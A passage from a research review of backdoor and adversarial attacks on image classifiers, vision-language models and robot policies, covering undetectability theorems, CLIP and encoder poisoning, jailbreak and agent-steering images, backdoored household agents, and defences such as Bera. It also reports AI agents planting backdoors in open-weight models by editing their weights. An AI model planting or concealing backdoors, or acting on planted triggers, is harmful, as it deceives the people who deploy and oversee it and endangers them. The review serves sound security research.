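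The argument assumes an idealised training method that removes all adversarial examples, which no practical method does. If honestly trained models also have adversarial examples, the backdoor key may give its holder little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder. The signature construction does give the key holder an ability nobody else has, but someone who inspects the weights may be able to detect the backdoor.

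### From one layer to image classifiers

For four years the white-box theorems barely applied to the networks people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker adds random noise to the weights of the fully connected layers at the end of the network and hides in it a weak, sparse signal that carries the trigger's effect to the target class. Distinguishing this model from one with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

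On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5 per cent for a small convolutional network, 93.5 per cent for ResNet-18 and 99.6 per cent for a vision transformer. The researchers tested three scanners, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on nine combinations of network and dataset. On average, the scanners had an advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from clean ones, where 0 is no better than guessing.

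The theorem compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, not with the original. Choudhary and colleagues justify this comparison by showing that, under a condition on how confidently the network classifies its inputs, the noise changes no labels, so a fair test should accept the noisy copy as clean. Yet their backdoored models lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. If noise alone changes no labels, an accuracy test would detect the larger losses. The guarantee holds in the limit of very wide layers, and it does not seem to describe all the tested models exactly.

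*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends the cryptographic approach to convolutional networks and transformers. It describes an earlier method that converts a network into a logic circuit, scrambles the circuit so that nobody can understand how it works, and converts it back. Choudhary and colleagues consider this scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, still impractical.

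For a narrower class of networks, Bogdanov and colleagues prove the stronger result that no test can reliably detect their backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. The network may be deep, but its first layer must consist of fixed random weights that compress the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The inputs must be whole numbers, as pixel values are. For n inputs and m first-layer outputs, the best possible test has an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so stronger compression hides the backdoor better.

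Adding this backdoor's key to a picture changes the picture a lot but hardly changes the network's output, which is the opposite of how an ordinary adversarial example works. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the output for an altered ankle boot was closer to the output for the original boot than the output for another boot was. An attacker could use this to make a system treat two different inputs as the same, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to make the system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

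### When a trigger is just another feature

More computing power wouldn't help a defender tell from the training set alone whether an attacker planted a pattern or it occurred naturally. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. After training, adding a hat to other pictures pushed the model towards "cat". A photographer who took many pictures of cats in hats could have produced much the same data by accident. A method that uses only the data would have to give the same result in both cases, so it can't tell which hats an attacker added.

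Every detector of poisoned data must therefore assume something about the attack or about clean data. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned pictures stand apart inside the network, and Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature φ, such as "contains a hat", let g(k) be the average score for the given label on pictures with that feature, after training on exactly k other pictures that have it. The strength of the feature is

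s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. If some other feature were stronger than the trigger, they argue, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one.

To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, most of them on random halves of CIFAR-10. From these they estimated how much each training picture raises the score of every other. Poisoned pictures should form a group that raise one another's scores unusually strongly. Finding the best group exactly is too slow, so the researchers ran an approximate search many times, removed the 10 per cent of pictures it selected most often, and retrained. In one experiment with 5 per cent poisoning, they removed 20 per cent.

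In all eight experiments, the retrained network's accuracy on triggered pictures was within one percentage point of its accuracy on clean ones. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older method, which assumes that poisoned pictures don't help the network classify clean ones, did slightly better in six experiments but worse in the two where the attacker had added the trigger to correctly labelled, otherwise unaltered pictures.

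The assumption failed once, when 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. Half the training set then contained so many triggered pictures that one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30 per cent samples fixed this. However, the researchers could see that something was wrong because they knew which pictures were poisoned, while a defender would not know and would have to guess.

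### Catching a trigger at run time

It may be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor by judging the model as a whole. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) therefore use a game to study whether a defender can recognise the triggered input when it arrives.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
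2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that differs from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender would have no way to tell which one was backdoored.

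With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − VC · ε, up to a constant factor in the second term. ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender labels a small random sample with the suspect function, learns a new function from the sample and compares the two on the input in question. With samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, roughly four in five contain no input where the suspect and honest functions differ, so a vote over many samples usually recovers the honest label. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the chance of failure is on the order of one in a thousand. Large image networks can have VC dimensions in the millions, so the backdoor would have to be far rarer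 for the defender to do as well.

That strategy takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defence also exists. Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, can treat a few inputs specially only at the end of an unusually long branch. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can therefore check the length of the branch that the input follows. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all logic circuits of moderate size. An attacker can then hide the trigger from a defender who has both the full circuit and the triggered input.

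The game only loosely models backdoors triggered by stickers in images. In the game, the trigger is a random ordinary input, whereas an attacker who sticks a yellow square on a stop sign chooses an input that hardly ever occurs.

### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands without first checking them for germs. The idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but is wrong on 15 per cent of random inputs. To add x and y safely, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results. Repeating this with different values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if somebody has corrupted the program's answer for x + y in particular.

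For models, the method requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check, and the true labels to follow a simple known form, which the defender has to assume. Suppose the model predicts a number and the true value is nearly linear in the inputs. To evaluate an input x*, the defender draws two random inputs that lie on a line with x*, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the two predictions to x*. Each of the two inputs looks like an ordinary random input, so an attacker can't have corrupted the predictions for many of them without lowering the model's average accuracy. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results.

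Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it evaluates the model at points close to x*, and an attacker who controls the model can corrupt its outputs throughout that neighbourhood.

The basic version of this method requires the model's typical error to be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept, where n is the number of inputs. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs and an acceptable error of 0.1, the typical error could be at most about 0.00000003. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also study polynomials, and functions of yes-or-no inputs that depend mainly on a few strong components. For the latter, the defender can rebuild an entire clean model. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs have any of these forms, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

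### Why ordinary triggers are still found

In the TrojAI image rounds, Reese and colleagues found that the best detectors separated most backdoored models from clean ones. This is consistent with the theorems because the organisers planted their triggers by poisoning the training data, while the theorems' undetectable backdoors require an attacker to set the weights or the random numbers directly.

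*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) suggests that the difference is fundamental. It considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In tests on four language models, the attack's success rate and the defender's accuracy at reconstructing the rule rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

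Kaneko's theorem should apply to image networks, since the proof doesn't depend on the type of model. But it assumes the defender has triggered examples, which the buyer of a suspicious model usually doesn't. It is also about reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned pictures themselves, as Turner and colleagues did with their perturbed aeroplanes.

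The hardness assumptions are probably the safest part of the undetectability theorems, at least those about lattices and signatures, which much of modern cryptography also relies on. The definition of an honest model is more open to question. For random first-layer weights the definition is clear, because an honest trainer draws them from a known distribution. No such distribution is known for the weights of a trained network, so Choudhary and colleagues had to supply one by adding noise. A buyer could avoid their backdoor by refusing every model with noise in its last layers, but would also refuse some harmless models.

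The theorems also assume that the buyer sees only the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply the random numbers for training and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only a buyer who already knows which procedure and data to ask for, and many buyers go to a supplier because they lack that knowledge.

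## How do the two attacks differ in models that describe scenes or act?

A classifier gives one label per picture, but many newer systems produce longer outputs. A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and replies in text. A robot policy takes camera pictures and an instruction and outputs a series of movements. In these systems, a trigger can start a whole series of actions, such as picking up a cup that nobody mentioned and placing it on a plate.

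Most of these systems first use an image encoder to turn the picture into tokens, which a language model processes together with the text tokens. Good encoders are expensive to train, so developers often download a published one and keep its weights fixed. An attacker who compromises one popular encoder can therefore affect many systems.

### One encoder, many systems

OpenAI trained CLIP, a widely used encoder, on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Training adjusts an image encoder f and a text encoder g together, raising the similarity score f(a) · g(b) when picture a and caption b belong together and lowering it when they don't. This requires no manual labeling, and nobody reviews the pictures.

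Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested how easily an attacker could exploit this. They put a small patch on some pictures, gave those pictures captions about the target class, and added them to a set of 3 million captioned pictures. With 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01 per cent of the set, the patch made the model pick the target class out of 1,000 classes about half the time. Chen and colleagues had backdoored a face-recognition model with fewer pictures and a higher success rate.

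Captions give the attacker less control than labels do. Training can match a poisoned picture to its caption by changing either the image encoder or the text encoder, and the attacker needs the image encoder to change. Using many different captions helps the attacker, because changing how the model represents one patch is then easier than changing how it represents every caption. In the backdoored models, any two pictures with the patch had a similarity of about 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary pictures.

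*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) alters finished encoders instead of their training data. It trains the encoder to represent any picture containing the trigger much as it represents a reference picture from the target class, such as a stop sign. Classifiers that others later build on the encoder inherit the backdoor, even if their own training data is clean. The attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time against a traffic-sign classifier built on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. It also worked on encoders released by Google and OpenAI, and usually lowered the resulting classifiers' accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

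The backdoor in *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) stays inactive until the user adapts the model. In visual prompt learning, the user keeps a downloaded network fixed and learns a border of pixels that makes it perform a new task. This border is in effect a universal perturbation with a useful purpose. *BADBONE* trains networks to respond to a trigger only when such a border is also present. The attacker trains with their own borders because they can't control the one the victim will learn. The success rate reached 98.66 per cent on CIFAR-10. A user who tests the network before adapting it is unlikely to find the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

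### False descriptions

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, planted backdoors in the encoders of two vision-language models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. They chose a target picture, such as a cat lying on a rug, and trained the encoder to produce nearly the same tokens for every triggered picture. If f is the clean encoder, f′ the backdoored one and Δ the trigger, the main part of the training raises

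cos( f′(x + Δ), f(x_target) ) + cos( f′(x), f(x) )

averaged over many pictures x. The first term makes triggered pictures resemble the target, and the second keeps ordinary pictures as they were.

The language model is unaltered, so it describes the cat fluently and answers further questions about it. Older backdoors in such models mostly made them insert a fixed sentence. This attack doesn't require the attacker to write the answers, because the model generates them from false visual information.

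Liu and Zhang also measured what changing the weights adds. They limited their trigger to 8/255 and compared it with a universal perturbation of the same size on the clean encoder. In captions for 10,000 pictures, the universal perturbation produced the target scene 25 per cent of the time on average with LLaVA and 2 per cent with MiniGPT-4, while the backdoor produced it 100 and 99 per cent of the time. The comparison probably understates what a universal perturbation can do, because the researchers adapted theirs from an attack meant for single pictures.

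They first optimised their trigger against the clean encoder, much as one computes a universal perturbation, instead of using an arbitrary pattern. They then trained the encoder to respond to it more strongly. A small change to the weights was therefore enough. When they tried Jia and colleagues' method on LLaVA's encoder, with a white square as the trigger, it produced the target scene only about 2 per cent of the time and badly damaged the encoder's normal performance, but it worked well on MiniGPT-4's encoder.

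Many older detectors don't apply to encoders, because there is no target class to search for. DECREE does apply, and looks for a small perturbation that gives many different pictures similar tokens. It flagged the encoders with the white-square backdoor but not those of Liu and Zhang. They had also used adversarial training to make their encoders ignore perturbations other than the trigger, which helped conceal the backdoor.

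### Steering a model without changing it

An attacker can also compute a picture that makes an unaltered vision-language model write a chosen text. The search works as it does for a classifier, but the loss covers every word. For a wanted text y₁, …, y_m and a question q, the attacker looks for a change δ within the budget that maximises

Σⱼ log p( yⱼ | x + δ, q, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁ )

where p is the probability of each word given the picture, the question and the words before it. The wanted text may be a false caption. It may also be the start of an answer that the model's safety training is supposed to prevent, and the picture is then a jailbreak. If the model operates a computer from screenshots, the text may be a command to click a certain button. The attacker then only has to get the picture onto a page that the agent opens.

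An adversarial image computed for one question or screen layout may fail with another. An attacker who doesn't know the question or layout in advance has to optimise the image over many of them, as with a universal perturbation, which makes the search harder.

Robots pose a further problem for attackers because the view changes whenever the camera moves, so a perturbation of one frame is of little use by the next. Attackers can instead use a visible patch or a texture on an object, which stays in the scene. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks of both kinds on robot policies.

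An optimised patch can hide an object from a clean object detector, much as a planted trigger can hide one from a backdoored detector. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, reports a related problem in trackers, which follow an object through a video. Disturbing only a few frames can cause a long-lasting tracking failure. A brief adversarial input can therefore have lasting effects if the system builds on its earlier estimates.

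An adversarial picture can also set off a backdoor planted through text. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that responds with an insult whenever the word "OpenAI" appears in the question. The researchers look for a faint change to a picture that gives one of the picture's tokens nearly the same values as the token for "OpenAI". Because the language model processes both kinds of token in the same way, the picture can trigger the insult even though the question is harmless.

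This attack requires a backdoored model's weights and knowledge of the original trigger, but it doesn't require anyone to have poisoned any pictures. Wang and colleagues report that it raised the success rate on the Gemma-3 model by up to 330 per cent. Since a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, the starting rate was at most about 23 per cent. They also found it more effective than searching directly for a picture that produces the wanted text, which suggests that the backdoor gives the search an easier target.

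### A trigger that starts a plan

Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*, define a backdoor as a change of policy. Their household agents receive a picture at each step t and choose the next action. If t̂ is the first step at which the trigger is visible, the attacker wants

- actions from the normal policy while t < t̂, and
- actions from the attacker's policy from t̂ onwards.

In one simulator, the trigger was a knife, and the attacker wanted the agent to put it on the sofa. In another, the trigger was a vase, and the attacker wanted the agent to drop it on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average.

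When the trigger appears, the agent abandons its instruction and pursues another goal, which is a fuller change of mode than in a classifier with one target class. The weights don't change during the switch, though. The model receives only the current picture and a record of earlier actions and their results, and that record presumably helps keep the attack going when the trigger leaves the view.

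The definition describes the attacker's goal, which ordinary training on a mixture of normal and malicious examples only roughly achieved. A trigger object such as a knife looks different from each angle, so the agents learned to recognise it imprecisely. In the worst case, an agent started the attack in 81.3 per cent of scenes without the trigger. The researchers then trained the agents on pairs of situations that differed only in whether the object was present, and false activations fell to zero in all four combinations of model and simulator they tested.

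Recognising the trigger and completing the attack turned out to be separate abilities. When Zhan and colleagues trained one agent on just the paired examples, it recognised the trigger almost perfectly but completed the attack only 58 to 68 per cent of the time. With both kinds of training, it recognised the trigger slightly less precisely but completed the attack 77.9 per cent of the time.

When the backdoor activated, an agent could write in its reasoning that it saw a knife, which satisfied a "KNIFE law". Someone who read this reasoning would have a good chance of noticing the backdoor, although an attacker could leave such sentences out of the training examples.

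### Robot arms

Making a robot fail is much easier than making it do a particular thing. *BadVLA* (2025) reports a backdoor that disrupted a simulated robot's task more than 95 per cent of the time when a block of pixels appeared. Backdoors triggered by a mug or a stick were nearly as reliable. But *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on robot policies, warns that some failures in such tests may come from the model's own limits rather than the attack. Huang and colleagues found that a clean version of OpenVLA, an open robot policy, failed 32.3 per cent of its tasks on average, and 56 per cent of the long ones, with the trigger object in view.

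They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task of picking up the trigger object and placing it on a plate. Clean policies never did this. One older attack made the robot fail its own task 94.2 per cent of the time but complete the attacker's task only 35.6 per cent of the time. Under every attack, the robots nearly always approached the trigger object. The weaker attacks failed later, when the robot was grasping, carrying or placing it.

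The first three rows of the table are results from Zhan and colleagues, and the rest are from Huang and colleagues. Clean success is the share of ordinary tasks completed when the trigger is absent, first for the backdoored model and then for a comparable clean one. All figures are percentages.

| System | Trigger | Attacker's task | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household agent, Qwen2-VL | Knife | Put it on the sofa | 77.9 | 18 / 17 |
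| Household agent, InternVL3 | Vase | Drop it on the floor | 80.8 | 26 / 24 |
| Household agent, GPT-4o | Vase | Drop it on the floor | 55.8 | 14 / 36 |
| Simulated arm, spatial tasks | Added object | Put it on a plate | 86.4 | 95.2 / 97.6 |
| Simulated arm, long tasks | Added object | Put it on a plate | 68.2 | 90.2 / 94.5 |
| Real arm, four tasks | Blue cup | Put it on a white plate | 57.5 | 60.0 / 62.5 |

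The household agents completed the attacker's task far more reliably than their normal tasks, probably because the attacker's task was always the same. The slightly higher clean success rates in the first two rows amount to a difference of one or two scenes out of 100, though Zhan and colleagues take them as a sign that their training can improve an agent. The GPT-4o agent, which they couldn't train on paired examples, lost more than half of its normal ability, and its owner would surely notice.

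The real arm failed its own task in 90 per cent of trials with the blue cup present. The same policy failed in 40 per cent of trials without the cup, so the trigger added about 50 percentage points to the failure rate.

Huang and colleagues poisoned only 1 per cent of the demonstrations, which was two per task for the real arm. Someone who could only slip two bad examples into a dataset might not be able to do the same, because the attacker in these experiments also ran the training and kept the updates from clean and poisoned examples separate. The attacker had also used the policy's weights to adjust the trigger object's texture, size and position in advance. On the simulated spatial tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 86.4 to 68.8 per cent with ordinary shared updates, and to 20.4 per cent with an unadjusted object. Adjusting the trigger therefore mattered more than separating the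 updates, but it took away some of the attacker's freedom to use any object at hand.

### Rebuilding the suspicious parts of a picture

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents Bera, a defence that repairs the camera image before a robot acts on it. The paper found that in the early layers of a backdoored policy's encoder, attention was similar with and without the trigger, but in the deeper layers it moved from the object the robot should grasp to the trigger. *DetectViT* found much the same pattern for patch triggers in image classifiers.

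Bera first collects the encoder's final tokens from episodes in which the robot behaved correctly, and computes their average μ and covariance Σ, which describes how they normally vary. For each token b of a new picture it then calculates

s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

which measures how unusual the token is. It also groups the tokens by how much attention they receive in the middle and deeper layers, and selects the group that receives the most. Only tokens that fail both tests count as suspicious. Bera masks the corresponding parts of the picture, and a separate network fills them in from their surroundings. The policy itself needs no retraining.

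The researchers tested Bera on real robots, using a checkerboard trigger that covered a tenth of the view and caused dangerous movements, such as hitting the table. Averaged over four tasks, Bera cut the attack success rate from 93.3 to 5.0 per cent for OpenVLA and from 93.3 to 8.3 per cent for another policy, DexGraspVLA. Task success without the trigger fell by about two percentage points for both. Each underlying figure comes from 30 trials, so one successful attack gives a rate of 3.33 per cent.

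A repaired robot must do its proper task as well as avoid the dangerous movement. With the Bera defence, DexGraspVLA completed its task in 74.2 per cent of triggered trials, compared with 34.2 per cent with the next best defence. In about one in six triggered trials with Bera, the robot apparently neither carried out the attack nor completed its task.

Bera was less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fits in among the objects on a table. A faint trigger spread over the whole picture, like the one used by Liu and Zhang, would probably be even harder to defend against, because there is no small region to replace. Li and colleagues also divide the tokens into six groups because the robot's arm has six joints, which is hard to justify because the groups describe regions of a picture rather than movements. Bera might also work against adversarial patches, since they can attract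 attention in the same way, but it was tested only on backdoors.

### Persistence, transfer and access

An adversarial image normally stops working when it leaves the camera's view, unless the system has stored something derived from it. A backdoor remains in the weights and can survive further training. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their simulated robot on clean demonstrations for 5,000 steps, attack success fell only from 86.4 to 73.4 per cent. The robot's success rate without the trigger also fell, from 95.2 to 90.2 per cent, so part of the decline probably reflects poorer performance overall. Compressing or blurring the camera images had a similarly small effect on attack success.

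Backdoors spread when people copy weights. Liu and Zhang's backdoor carried over from the smaller version of LLaVA to the larger one without further work, as expected, since both use the same encoder. A model with an independently trained encoder would be unaffected. Adversarial examples can transfer without copied weights, but a shared public encoder also helps the attacker, who can compute gradients for the first part of every system built on it.

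An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without access to the model's weights, just as one can compute an adversarial image without them. Zhan and colleagues did this to GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Once the backdoor is in place, an everyday object can trigger it without the attacker being present. However, an agent that misbehaves whenever it sees an object as common as a kitchen knife will soon be noticed.

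Planting a backdoor may also require less expertise than before. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, November 2026) reported that AI agents had planted visual backdoors in several open-weight vision-language models by editing the models' weights rather than training them. The backdoors succeeded 93 to 100 per cent of the time on content moderation and 78 to 100 per cent of the time on reading text. An AI agent that inspected the weights flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones.

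### Evidence from deployed systems

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using a visual backdoor against a deployed system. Researchers planted all the backdoors described above on their own machines or in their own copies of a model. Jia and colleagues altered copies of encoders Google and OpenAI had released, and Zhan and colleagues backdoored a private version of GPT-4o, so neither team changed the models other people use.

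Attackers have used manipulated images against deployed classifiers. NIST describes phishing pages made to evade such systems, but these pages are not evidence that attackers compute perturbations to do it.

The two records may differ partly because evasions are easier to discover than backdoors. After an evasion, an investigator may still have the manipulated image and can run it through the model again. After a backdoor has acted, the investigator may know only that a robot once picked up the wrong cup. In Huang and colleagues' trials, even the clean policy failed 37.5 per cent of its tasks on the real arm, so one more failure would attract little attention.
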